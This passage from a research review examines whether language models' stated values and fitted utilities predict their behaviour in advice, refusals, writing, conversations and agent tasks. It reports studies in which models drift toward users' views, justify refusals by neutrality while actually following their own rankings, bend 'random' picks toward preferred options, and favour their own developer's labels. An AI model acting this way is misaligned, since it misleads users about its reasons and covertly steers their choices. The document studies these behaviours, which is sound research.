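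Chance would produce about one significant value out of 16, so there is probably a real relation. It is modest, because a rank correlation of 0.55 puts about 69% of pairs of models in the right order. The researchers also chose the six values using all 28 models, which left none to test them on. Several of the models come from the same developers, and a developer's training methods could explain both a model's values and its resistance to misuse. A stricter test would choose the values using some developers' models and predict the HarmBench scores of other developers' models, with the average score of similar-sized models as a baseline.

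Chiu and colleagues also report that values predict risky behaviour within the dilemmas. For instance, when a model picked an action labelled with truthfulness, that action was 78% less likely to involve power-seeking. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied both the value labels and the risk labels for the same actions, so the result mostly reflects how honest and power-seeking actions overlap in the dilemmas. The model under test contributes only its picks. The same caution applies to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which uses the dilemmas to calculate both a value ranking and a misalignment score, the percentage of relevant dilemmas in which the model takes the risky action. Agreement between the two would not be evidence of prediction, because both come from the same set of choices.

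Later work has mostly weakened the case for using stated values as predictors. *Mind the Gap* put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt, with an instruction to follow it whenever values conflicted. This often reduced the agreement between the ranking and the model's dilemma choices, including for all the Claude models. Blandfort and Pawar ran the most careful test of predictions from statements. They chose the wording of their questions on one set of conditions, then kept it fixed and scored the predictions on held-out conditions. A question that framed each situation as a conflict between the model's stated values reached a correlation of 0.09, which puts 53% of pairs of conditions in the right order. Predictions from the average measured behaviour of the other models reached 0.53, or 68% of pairs.

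Blandfort and Pawar also showed the models the exact test questions and had them predict their own answers, which raised the correlation to 0.24. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" gave a correlation of 0.28, and other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35. They conclude that a model's statements reflect a general theory of how AI assistants behave, biased in the model's own favour, since the models predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent. This conclusion matters most where models differ. On academic questions, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to one model, so self-knowledge could add almost nothing.

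### Three explanations and a design to separate them

A gap between a model's stated values and its choices could have at least three causes. A stated value may have no stable influence on the model's choices. It may have an influence that the measurements are too noisy to show. Or it may influence the choices, but other values involved in the situations outweigh it.

Researchers can estimate the effect of noise from repeated measurements, as they do for the noise ceiling. The agreement between two measurements of a quantity is its reliability, and the corrected correlation is

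$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{statements}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{behaviour}}}}$$

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, applied this correction to 25 models. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits specific to language models, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers, and had people rate the models' replies to ordinary requests. Before correction, the average correlation between the questionnaire answers and the ratings was 0.09. For verbosity, the correction raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.71, so noise may account for much of that gap, although the uncorrected figure could plausibly be anything from −0.18 to 0.70. Noise can't explain the mismatch for caution, where people's ratings were the most reliable (0.62) but the correlation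 was −0.14 before correction and −0.18 after.

The same study shows that when a model's stated values fail to predict its choices, the problem may lie in the statements alone. Contreras measured the same habits with direct ratings and with questions that offered four responses to a short scenario. Both formats are self-reports, yet their rankings of the 25 models were unrelated (average correlation −0.07), so at least one must be measuring something other than the intended habit.

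Showing that a model lacks a value is harder, because a model can understand a value without being guided by it. Huang, Qin and colleagues named a value and had four models pick the action that expressed it. The models were right 88.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy fell slightly when the models instead had to play a person who held that value. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped the most, by 3.9 points on average. So the models can usually match an action to a value, but this doesn't show that the value affects their choices when nobody mentions it.

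The dilemmas also involve other values. Chiu and colleagues recalculated the rankings separately for actions that affected humans and actions that affected other AI systems. Averaged over ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher and privacy 5.9 places higher when humans were affected. Their scoring also credits a win to every value behind a chosen action, so privacy may rank first partly because it often appears alongside respect.

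One experiment could separate the three explanations. Suppose the value in question is privacy. The researcher writes pairs of situations that differ in one respect. In the bare version, only privacy and one other value are at stake. In the full version, something else is too, such as a patient's life. The model answers every situation many times, in both orders, and states its values in separate conversations with neutral answers allowed. The explanations then predict different results:

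| Explanation | Repeated answers to one situation | Some situations used to predict others | Stated ranking used to predict choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy measurement | Disagree | Poor, but improves with more runs | Poor, but improves with more runs |
| Absent construct | Agree | No better than with shuffled value labels | Poor in both versions |
| Other values at stake | Agree | Good | Good in the bare version, poor in the full one |

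If a model's choices in some situations predict its choices in others, but its stated ranking fails to predict them even in the bare versions, the choices follow values that the questionnaire didn't capture. The results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in LitmusValues look most like this, though the evidence is weak because the rankings cover only 16 values.

To check that competing values explain the failure in the full versions, the researcher can fit a weight for each value on some of the situations, as Freedman and Toni did for attributes of drugs and policies, and predict choices in the rest. Fitting all the weights together also handles values that appear side by side, because it estimates what privacy adds when respect is already present. Another model's choices should again serve as a baseline. For a first version of this test, the researcher could fit the weights on existing LitmusValues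 dilemmas from four domains, predict the choices in a fifth, and see how much of the predictive accuracy remains when the stated ranking replaces the fitted weights.

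## Free-form answers and written work

People usually ask a language model for advice, an essay or a translation rather than a choice between two labelled options, and it answers in its own words. The model's choice is easiest to identify when the answer is only the name of one item.

### Open questions with short answers

Mazeika and colleagues asked models which one painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, without listing any paintings. For each question of this kind, they checked whether the model's answer had the highest utility for that model among all the possible answers. The share of answers that did rose with the models' MMLU scores and passed 60% for the largest models of early 2025. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions as they scale up, even when they can answer freely.

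Whether 60% is high depends on what a model that followed its utilities exactly would score. The Bradley-Terry formula extends to a list of any length:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

If a question has ten possible answers with utilities spaced one unit apart, a model that follows this formula names the best one 63% of the time. If the spacing is two units, it names the best one 86% of the time. So a score of 60% could be close to the noise ceiling or well below it, depending on the spacing. Naming the second-best painting also lowers the score as much as naming the worst. Using log loss to compare the frequency of each answer with its predicted probability would avoid both problems.

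A second difficulty is that a painting's fame can affect both kinds of answer. A model that has read a lot about the museum may name its best-known painting when asked an open question and also pick that painting in every forced choice. The utilities fitted to those choices then predict the open answer, but another model's utilities might predict it just as well.

Mazeika and colleagues also measured this share for Llama 3.1 8B before and after they retrained it to choose like a simulated citizens' assembly. It fell from 36.6% to 30.0%, and they conclude that the model still mostly used its utilities. Scoring the old free-form answers against the new utilities would be more informative. If the old answers also scored 30%, the free-form answers may not have changed at all when the forced choices did. If they scored much lower, the retraining must have changed both.

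### Advice on where to donate

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute later published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, compares models' preferences with three kinds of behaviour. The researchers tested five leading models from two companies, using 72 entities that a person might donate to, but did not name the models or say what kind of entities they used. They measured preferences and behaviour in separate conversations, which avoids the priming that Kocielnik and colleagues found when a questionnaire came first.

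They measured preferences in two ways. First, they asked the models which of two entities had the more positive impact on the world, five times for each of the 2,556 pairs, and turned the answers into ratings. Second, they had the models rank 36 of the entities in a single reply. The ratings and the models' own rankings had a rank correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 for every model.

A simulated user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two entities to give it to, and each of the five models had to reply with one name. The ranking from each model's advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with its ranking from the preference questions, which means that about 89% to 94% of pairs were in the same order. When the user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91, or about 80% to 87% of pairs in the same order.

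These zero-shot predictions are accurate, but judging which entity does the most good is nearly the same as judging which one deserves a donation, and the $100,000 prompt included an instruction to give more to the more useful entities. The advice on pairs agreed slightly better with the pairwise preferences than the 36-entity lists did, although the lists answered the original question. The two correlations are not strictly comparable, because the advice covered all 72 entities. Changing the format of the answer apparently mattered at least as much as changing the question.

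In a revised abstract, Slama and colleagues add that some simulated users had priorities that conflicted with the model's preferences, and report that all five models gave advice in line with their own preferences. Another model's ranking would be a useful baseline here too.

### Refusals as evidence

The models often refused to advise on donations, so for the main experiment the researchers started each reply with a statement of compliance. They also ran a version without that statement, repeating each question until the model gave a valid answer or had failed 100 times. In all five models, questions about less-preferred entities took more attempts, with rank correlations between 0.57 and 0.83.

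The effect is larger when a model dislikes both options. For one model, the researchers' regression implies that a pair of entities one standard deviation below average needs about nine more attempts than an average pair, while a pair one standard deviation above average needs only about three fewer. Dropping refused pairs from a test set therefore removes mostly comparisons among the least-preferred entities, whose utilities may be hardest to estimate.

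The stated reasons for refusing also changed. Three models justified 51% to 61% of their refusals for the least-preferred quarter of entities by saying that donating is a personal decision, compared with 96% to 99% for the most-preferred quarter. They appealed to neutrality much more often with the least-preferred entities. A user who received a single refusal could not tell that it depended on the model's ranking.

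### The same entities as a prize

The third kind of behaviour was task performance. The simulated user was in a competition and would win $1,000 for a correct yes-or-no answer about a short passage, then give the money to a named entity. The researchers ran 9,427 questions from BoolQ, a reading comprehension benchmark, for each of the 72 entities.

Two models answered more accurately for entities they preferred, with rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. A third tended to answer less accurately for entities it preferred, with a correlation of −0.24, and −0.29 on a second set of 3,270 questions. The other two showed no reliable relation between preference and accuracy.

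The effect behind the correlation of 0.64 is tiny. That model's accuracy was 88.9% for its least-preferred entities and 89.5% for its most-preferred ones, a difference of about 64 correct answers in 9,427. The correlation can be this high because averaging over thousands of questions per entity reduces the noise, so even a very small difference can put the entities in a fairly consistent order. An entity's utility is almost useless for predicting a single answer.

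Refusals also became inconsistent. Three models sometimes refused the reading questions. When giving donation advice, all three had refused more often for entities they liked less, but on the reading questions only one showed this pattern (0.69). Another refused more often for entities it liked better (−0.54), and the third showed no significant relation. Preference had no significant effect on agent tasks with the same kind of prize in any model, though the researchers did too few runs to detect a small effect.

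### Offering a reward for better writing

Extra effort shows little in accuracy on a yes-or-no question. Zhou and Ackerman chose tasks where it could show more: persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on what went wrong in a technical incident (postmortems), and Chinese-to-English translations.

The researchers started from their estimated utilities for seven models and four kinds of outcome, which had already predicted held-out choices well. The rankings were also sensible in that saving more members of the same group nearly always had a higher utility than saving fewer.

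The researchers then turned these outcomes into prizes. For example, a model might enter an essay competition on whether cities should expand bike lanes at the expense of street parking. If its essay won, a sponsor would fund a conservation project expected to save 60 giant pandas. A second prompt differed only in the prize. One prize came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. The researchers told the model that the judges would see only the essay and that it should not mention the sponsor.

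Three other language models judged each pair of texts without seeing the prizes. They read the texts in both orders and could declare a tie. There were 75 pairs for each combination of model, task and kind of outcome, which made 8,400 comparisons in total.

The text written for the high-utility prize won 51.2% of the decided comparisons (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task was reliably above 50%. Wider utility gaps between the prizes did not raise the win rate, and neither did letting the models reason first, which the researchers tried on the essays.

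The win rates leave out ties, and the judges picked a winner in only 3,865 of the 8,400 comparisons. Even at the top of the interval, the text with the better prize would win about 25 of every 100 comparisons, lose 21 and tie 54.

### Why the controls matter

A null result like this might arise simply because the models already write as well as they can, the judges can't tell good work from average work, or the models ignore the sentence about the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman ran three further comparisons to check these explanations. The table gives the share of decided comparisons won by the condition named first.

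| Comparison | All tasks | Essays | Grant abstracts | Postmortems | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility prize against low-utility prize | 51.2% | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Instruction to make the greatest effort against no instruction | 76.8% | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

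The effort instruction told the model that the work was extremely important and it should take the greatest care. It reliably improved the result in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models had room to improve and the judges noticed when they did. The judges also noticed the effect of the role cue, which changed only an adjective. In the harmful condition, winning would fund something like research on bioweapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. After the researchers removed refusals, the remaining texts were worse than those written for a competition with no sponsor, so the sentence about the sponsor can affect the writing.

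Tests without such a control are much harder to interpret. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the models solved 57.74% with a high-utility prize, 59.46% with a low-utility prize and 57.32% with none. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an online summary of the study, reports that even the strongest appeal for effort the researchers could write didn't raise scores on that benchmark. If nothing in the prompt changes the score, the lack of a prize effect is weak evidence about whether the models want the prize. The same caution applies to the reading test of Slama and colleagues, which had no condition that simply told the models to try harder.

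Zhou and Ackerman's design also lacks a control prize that improves the writing. Their harmful prizes made it worse, and their exhortations made it better without changing the prize. High-utility prizes did no better than the prompt the exhortation had beaten, which offered money for a children's hospital (win rate 48.6%, interval 45.7% to 51.4%). Against a competition with no stated prize, the win rate didn't rise with the prize's utility. So no good outcome measurably improved the writing, whatever its rank. This may be true of promised rewards in general, not just of outcomes ranked by utility. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier work on promising models a tip for a correct answer. If a tip improved essays in this setup and a high-utility outcome did not, the problem would be with the utilities, not with promised rewards in general.

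### Where a small effect could hide

The prizes covered only part of the range a utility scale could have. In three of the four kinds of outcome, even the lowest-ranked prize was good, such as saving one cockroach. The utility fits left out the harmful prizes. If they had been included, they would presumably have ranked lowest, and utility would then have predicted quality at least at the bottom of the scale.

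The policy proposals give a hint of this. They are the only kind of outcome whose bottom third includes things a model might object to, such as a nationwide ban on abortion or mass deportation. When the researchers sorted the comparisons into ten groups by utility gap, the group with the widest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3%. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, the excess came entirely from policies and seems to reflect worse writing for disliked policies, not better writing for favoured ones. With ten groups, one high value could be partly luck, but the result fits a relation that is flat over most of the scale and drops at the bottom.

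The judges may also have missed some differences between the texts. The exhortation made essays about 17 words longer and postmortems about 66 words longer, with rarer words, and the judges tended to favour longer texts. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that the preferences of language models used as judges do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. Such judges may easily notice the changes an exhortation makes but miss that a writer has checked a figure twice.

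Zhou and Ackerman partly covered this by having a fourth model compare the texts on specific features, including the accuracy of names and numbers in translations. With mechanical measures such as length, they tracked 59 features in total. The exhortation moved 88.1% of them in the direction the judges favoured, while the high-utility prize moved 52.5%, about what chance would produce. The grant abstracts came closest to showing an effect of the high-utility prize. They were about five words longer with it and won 53.8% of decided comparisons, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

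### Is the offer believable?

One commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires?* thought the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. The post's author replied that the harmful prizes appeared in the same prompts and did change the writing. The author also said that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning and much more often took the offer at face value, according to two other language models that read the reasoning.

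The reply about reasoning is the better of the two. A model may write worse for a bioweapons sponsor without believing the sponsor exists, because training may have made it wary of the topic even in fiction. A model offered pandas has no such reflex. For the offer to affect its writing, it would have to believe that the sponsor exists and that a better essay would noticeably raise its chance of winning against rivals it knows nothing about.

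Another commenter suggested a more natural story, in which a student who plans a career saving giant pandas needs help to pass a class. The commenter then pointed out that this would compare one person's career with another's, not pandas with human lives. The author agreed that realism is hard to achieve, since the model may also infer from a scenario with vivid stakes what the researchers hope to see.

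A third objection was that training might already have pushed quality as high as it goes. The author replied that there was still room to improve, because exhortations easily beat a baseline that high-utility prizes did not beat. The same commenter asked whether models without later helpfulness training would behave differently. Nobody has tested that here, and the author saw no reason to expect such models to act on their preferences more.

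The most useful suggestion was to run the experiment on people, which the author said was beyond the project's scope and budget. Without that comparison, nobody knows how much better people would write about bike lanes for the sake of 60 pandas than for one cockroach. If their writing were not measurably better, the test would miss preferences in people as well.

### Choosing an outcome and working for it

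*Do LLMs Have Desires?* argues that motivating behaviour is a defining feature of human goals and values, so someone who values A over B works harder for A. On this view, a model's preference ranking is no evidence of desires if it never affects how hard the model works.

Utilities fitted to forced choices describe which of two outcomes the model picks when it can have either. They don't measure how carefully it works toward each one. People often prefer one outcome to another without working harder for it. A surgeon would rather save a thousand patients than one, but she would be appalled at the idea of operating less carefully on a single patient.

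In the simplest economic account, extra effort is worthwhile if

$$\Delta p \times u > c$$

where Δp is how much the effort raises the chance of getting the outcome, u is the value of the outcome, and c is the cost of the effort. A prize makes a difference when the cost is high enough that a small prize doesn't justify it and a large one does. Nobody knows what c would be for a language model writing a 300-word essay. If it is close to zero, every prize in the experiment justifies full effort and the ranking has nothing to decide. The exhortation results count against this explanation, since models that were already making full effort should not have improved when told to. They fit better with a model that writes at a default standard unless the prompt asks for a different one.

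The strength of a preference also matters, because an incentive's effect depends on it. Zhou and Ackerman collected the forced choices with random sampling switched off, so the model gives the same answer every time whether its preference is slight or strong. Such choices are much better evidence of which outcome the model prefers than of how strongly it prefers it. This is a bigger problem for rankings of countries or religions than when the prizes are a thousand lives and one life.

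Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent forced choices are not evidence that a preference works as an incentive or affects behaviour in other contexts. Their data support the first claim for the prizes they offered. The second claim is too broad, because the donation advice closely followed the measured preferences in all five models.

This also weakens their suggestion that misaligned-looking preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. Their models valued people from some countries well above people from others. Such a ranking can matter even if the model has no motivation, because a user may ask it which of two aid projects to fund. The effect would also depend on how far people follow the advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants gave an average of £25.8 to charity after talking to a language model and £30.4 without advice, a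 difference that was not statistically significant. That study measured how much people gave, which may be harder to change than where they give.

Zhou and Ackerman acknowledge that preferences might drive behaviour in settings or models they did not test. For example, a model has few chances to give up early when it writes a short text in one go, and *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in an agent task that earns a donation depends on who receives the donation.

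### Why advice follows the ranking and writing quality does not

The most likely explanation is that donation advice is about the item itself. The model has to evaluate the item to answer, and it does so in much the same way as when the researchers measured its preferences. In the essay competition, the item appears in a sentence about the sponsor, and the task doesn't require the model to evaluate it. The ranking can affect the essay only if the model's opinion of the item, such as pandas, influences how it writes about an unrelated topic, such as bike lanes.

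Refusals are the best evidence for this because the models, entities and behaviour stay the same across contexts. When the entity was the subject of the question, all five models refused more often for entities they ranked low. When the entity was only the recipient of a prize for a reading question, this relation held in one model, reversed in another and was absent in the other three. In factor-model terms, the entities keep their scores while the loading changes with context. The loading is large and positive for advice, but small and with no reliable sign for reading comprehension.

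Slama and colleagues offer two explanations. Training in helpfulness may push models to do good work for any user, which would hide the effect of a weak preference. Or the preferences may be shallow associations learned from text, strong enough to order a list but too weak to change anything else. In models with less helpfulness training, preferences should affect the quality of work if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is.

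A researcher could test how much the item's position matters by moving it into the work. Instead of promising money for an entity, the prompt would ask for a grant abstract on that entity's behalf, and judges would compare the abstracts. Some causes are easier to write about than others, so a raw correlation between utility and quality would be weak evidence. The researcher should therefore compare two choosers that rank a pair of entities in opposite orders and check whether each writes better for the one it prefers. Such pairs are scarce among large models because their utilities are similar, but one model under two very different personas would supply them. Gilg and colleagues found that the rankings of an evil persona and the default assistant are slightly opposed.

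## Conversations and the actions of agents

A language model writes an essay in a single response, but an agent that books a flight has to search, read the results, set filters, compare fares and pay. A preference could affect any of these steps. The item is also often part of the task, as in the donation advice. It may be the recipient of a payment or a product in a basket.

### What changes over many steps

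After ten messages, a model is choosing in a context that it partly wrote. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) used a judge to classify every reply in 289 five-turn conversations, for example as neutral or as agreeing with a claim. The classification stayed the same for all five turns in only 31.5% of the conversations. In 26.6%, the model was neutral or refused at first and agreed by the end.

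Some of this movement may come from the judge's errors. If the judge mislabelled one reply in ten at random, a model that never changed its position would get five identical verdicts only about 59% of the time. But random errors are a poor explanation for why the models typically started balanced and drifted towards the user's side.

Longer conversations can drift further. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), a score for each turn's agreement with the previous one rose from 0.279 in the first three turns to 0.688 around turn 20. According to *Model vs. User* (2026), a model's own values show most strongly in its first reply and then weaken under the user's influence. Utilities fitted to single questions should therefore predict the first reply best. By the tenth reply, a predictor that uses only the user's opinions might be more accurate.

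The researcher has to work out what options an agent had, because nobody lists them for it. For example, an agent that never opened the second page of search results hasn't rejected the products on it. Instructions narrow the choice further. If the user asks for the cheapest fare, the booking is very weak evidence of which airline the model prefers.

A long run also provides less evidence than its length suggests. Once an agent concludes that the user cares about price, many of its later decisions follow from that. If ten decisions in a run have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, they provide about as much evidence as 2.7 independent ones, so new runs on new tasks add more evidence than extra steps.

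### A ranking from single replies, tested in conversations

In the online post *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, Tim and co-authors fitted a ranking of values to single replies and then checked it in longer conversations. They started from 43,960 chat questions that other researchers had written to set two values against each other. The questions drew on 3,302 values from *Values in the Wild* (2025), a catalogue of the values Anthropic's Claude models expressed in real conversations with users.

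In one question, a volunteer on a cold case asks how police recover deleted files from a suspect's hard drive. The two values being compared are "legal justice" and "experience sharing". Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical details. A grading model scored its reply 2 out of 6 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing, so legal justice won.

The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these wins for each language model, with an extra term for questions worded to favour one value. They then split the questions at random 50 times, each time refitting on 90% of them and predicting the winners in the other 10%. Accuracy was 88.1% for Grok-4, 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 63.9% for GPT-4o, 62.6% for o3 and 62.4% for o4-mini.

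This is a held-out pair test in which the answers are free text. Each value appears in only about 27 questions on average, so noisy estimates may explain some of the low scores. Asking each question several times would show how close 62% is to the noise ceiling. The high scores may be too high if the set contains several questions about the same two values, because a random split would put some of them in the fit and others in the test. It would also help to know how often one could pick the winner just by choosing the value that the wording favours.

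For the conversations, the researchers used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. In Petri, one language model, the auditor, talks to the model under test and can simulate tools for it. A grader then scores the transcript. The researchers kept four models whose rankings had predicted held-out questions well, and had Claude Opus 4.5 select 20 pairs of values with clear predicted preferences. They ran each pair four times.

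The Petri scores agreed with the ranking about which of two values was higher more often than chance. GPT-4.1-mini did worst, which the researchers think is probably because its predicted preferences were weaker. Its utilities for "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint" differ by 1.73, while Grok-4's differ by 7.10. But a gap of 1.73 still means that dramatic craft should win 85% of the time, so weaker preferences may not be the whole explanation.

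The fit used no conversations, so this is a zero-shot test, but an easy one because the researchers chose predictable models and wide gaps. The auditor also worked from descriptions of the values, which Claude had written after reading example questions from the original set, so some information from the original context carried over into the test. With 20 pairs, random guessing would get at least 14 right about 6% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

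The ranking was less reliable at predicting which of two models would lean further towards a value, and worked only for some pairs. This is a stricter test than the first, which a ranking can pass by capturing what most models have in common.

Tim and co-authors also tried to use the rankings to change refusals. They wrote ten questions that a model might or might not refuse, such as a request for reasons why women are terrible drivers, and added details that appealed to a value the model ranked highly. For Grok-4, which ranks academic excellence highly, the user mentions a calculus final. The additions generally made no difference. This is weak evidence against the rankings, since a boast about calculus doesn't make academic excellence depend on the model's answer.

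*Values in the Wild* describes the values Claude expressed in deployed conversations, but it doesn't predict anything. The extraction prompt told a language model to count only values the assistant stated explicitly, and to ignore ordinary politeness and text the assistant had only edited for the user. A value that affects many replies without being stated would therefore rarely appear. The counts also depend on what users ask. A researcher could test predictions on chat logs by finding conversations in which users asked for a recommendation between two things, and predicting the answer from utilities fitted to other data.

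### Predicting picks and persistence from ratings

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a model's ratings predict its choices when users ask it to choose at random. They listed 100 things a group of friends might do in Los Angeles, from hiking to a strip club crawl. Each model rated each activity from 0 to 100, twenty times across five wordings. In separate conversations, users offered the model two activities and asked it to pick one completely at random.

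In some runs the model had one of two tools: one returned the time in seconds to six decimal places, and the other flipped a fair coin. The researchers correlated each activity's average rating with how often the model picked it across 10,000 pairings.

| Model | No tool | Clock | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
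| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

If a model picks at random, its picks' loading on its own preferences should be zero. Without a tool, the loading was clearly positive in all four models, and with the coin it was about zero. The clock left more room for bias, because the models often decided what the time meant after reading it. Claude Opus 4.7 rated climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and nightclub bottle service at 20.5. In one run, it decided that an even number meant the mountain. In another, where that rule would have selected the nightclub, it used a different rule and picked the mountain again. Neither Claude model showed bias at its maximum reasoning setting, so a model's ratings predict its picks only in some configurations.

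As with the reading questions, a high correlation doesn't show that the ratings strongly affect a single pick. Each activity appeared in about 200 pairings, so the correlation could reach 0.82 even if the true selection rates had a standard deviation of only five percentage points.

A model might also pick what it thinks is good for the user. Betley and colleagues collected ratings of that too, and checked how well each set of ratings predicted the picks with the other held constant. Without tools, the model's own liking predicted the picks better for Claude Opus 4.7 (0.44 against 0.08) and Gemini (0.39 against 0.03). Both predicted GPT-5.5's picks, and the user's welfare was the better predictor for Claude Opus 4.8 (0.35 against 0.14).

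An exploratory experiment in the same paper measured effort by counting how many times a model attempted a task before giving up. The user asked the model to send 0.01 bitcoin to a named recipient, but the sending tool always returned an error. The models had separately rated how much they would like a $10 donation to each recipient. The correlation between rating and average number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

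With about sixteen recipients, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 0.8, so only Claude's correlation is clearly positive. The averages also leave out refusals. GPT-5.5 refused to send money to the Trump campaign in 47 of 50 runs, leaving three runs to measure its persistence. The researchers stopped Gemini after 300 turns in 12.5% of its runs, mostly for the recipients it tried hardest to pay, so its averages are too low. A model may also give up sooner on a controversial recipient out of caution about the payment rather than because it likes the recipient less.

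Still, preference was correlated with effort here, unlike in Zhou and Ackerman's writing tasks, perhaps because the recipient is part of the request.

Utility alone can't explain all the persistence, however. Claude and Gemini tried harder when the user let them choose the recipient than for any recipient the user named, even when it was the same one they chose.

### Values inferred from the behaviour

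The ratings in those two experiments come from separate conversations, so they could have failed to predict the behaviour. Most of the other experiments in *Value Leakage* lack this check, because the paper infers the value from the behaviour that value is supposed to explain.

In one experiment, coding agents read a file of ten questions, each with four answers, and had to save the best answer to each. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but each carried a randomly assigned label naming one of four models. An unbiased agent would choose each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, chose answers labelled Claude 3 Opus 37% of the time and answers labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time. On everyday questions, OpenAI's agent Codex chose answers labelled GPT-4o more often than those labelled Claude 3 Opus, but on proofs it chose the two equally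 often.

Because the labels were assigned at random, we can tell that the names affected the agents' picks. It is less certain that the agents favoured their own company, because they might have thought its models were better. Betley and colleagues asked the underlying models to rate the abilities of the four labelled models. The ratings correctly predicted that both agents would prefer the larger models. On everyday questions, however, Claude rated Claude 3 Opus below GPT-4o but chose the Claude 3 Opus label more often. That mismatch is the best evidence for an own-company preference. But Codex showed no such preference among the large models on proofs, and a third agent, based on Alibaba's Qwen, favoured Anthropic's labels.

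When the researchers told the agents to load only the columns needed for a fair assessment, Claude Code's bias disappeared but Codex's did not. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed the bias in both.

Inferring values from behaviour is even riskier when several values could explain the same bias. The researchers asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that money would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates on the good cause's side about 90% of the time, which suggests moral values. But the bias was among the strongest when the only consequence was that the user and a friend would have to run 200 metres naked. It is unclear from the estimates whether one value explains both cases.

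A null result is just as ambiguous. GPT models showed no reliable bias towards OpenAI when answering questions about the AI industry. The researchers point out that the models might not favour OpenAI, or might favour it and keep that out of their answers. A separate forced-choice measurement of the models' attitudes to the companies would help tell which is true.

### The page and the software around the model

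Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, tested how far an agent follows the values in its instructions. They built copies of six kinds of website, such as a shop modelled on Amazon and a booking site modelled on Google Flights. Four agents did 14 tasks on these sites, such as buying milk or renting a car. The instructions described a user with either one of six values, such as frugality or tradition, or one of six concrete preferences, such as vegan food. Some instructions included neither. The researchers kept 427 completed runs.

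Runs whose instructions included the same value had more similar sequences of actions than runs with different values (average similarity 0.17 against 0.08, where 1 means identical). Most of the agents took fewer steps on the six tasks with discount or bestseller badges. When its instructions included a value, GPT-4o averaged 2.60 steps on these tasks and 5.86 on those without badges. DeepSeek and Claude also took far fewer steps, but the drop for OpenAI's Operator was small enough to be chance. Differences between the tasks may account for part of the gap, although a regression that controlled for task type still found an effect.

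In the headphones task, agents shopping for a frugal user consistently bought the first pair with a discount badge, even when a comparable pair without one cost less. A utility fitted only to price would predict the cheaper pair. To predict the actual choice, the fit would also need to include the badge and the pair's position on the page as attributes, as in the choice models for drugs and policies.

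Agents whose instructions mentioned no value tended to buy cheap products. The milk they chose was, on average, cheaper than about 72% of the options, and the headphones cheaper than about 91%. Gebreegziabher and colleagues describe this as an implicit value of frugality. They inferred it from only three kinds of product, and the agents may have assumed that most users want a low price. Asking the same models to choose between two cartons of milk described in plain text, with and without a user in the scenario, would test that explanation.

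The researchers also report that runs faithful to the user's value took more steps. They call the effect medium to large, saying that the degree of faithfulness explains 13% of the variation in steps. Their test statistic implies about 3%, so the number of steps is a poor guide to whether an agent followed the value.

An agent's behaviour also depends on its harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, built 4,335 tasks in which an agent can serve either of two conflicting values. A judge scores each whole run on both values, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the results into a ranking. When they gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, the rankings differed greatly.

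Some of that difference may come from the scoring, since a multiple-choice answer selects one option while the judge grades each value on several criteria. Repeating each format would show how much the rankings vary by chance. The comparison still suggests that a ranking from multiple-choice answers may poorly predict what the same model does with tools.

Other models' agents may be a better guide to how a model will act as an agent than its own conversations are. Of the 14 models, 11 ranked care or loyalty first among five moral values, and four models from three companies ranked all five in the same order. The harness changed the rankings by different amounts in different models, so a researcher can't predict a new combination of model and harness just by adding the harness's usual effect to the model's usual ranking.

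### A test to register in advance

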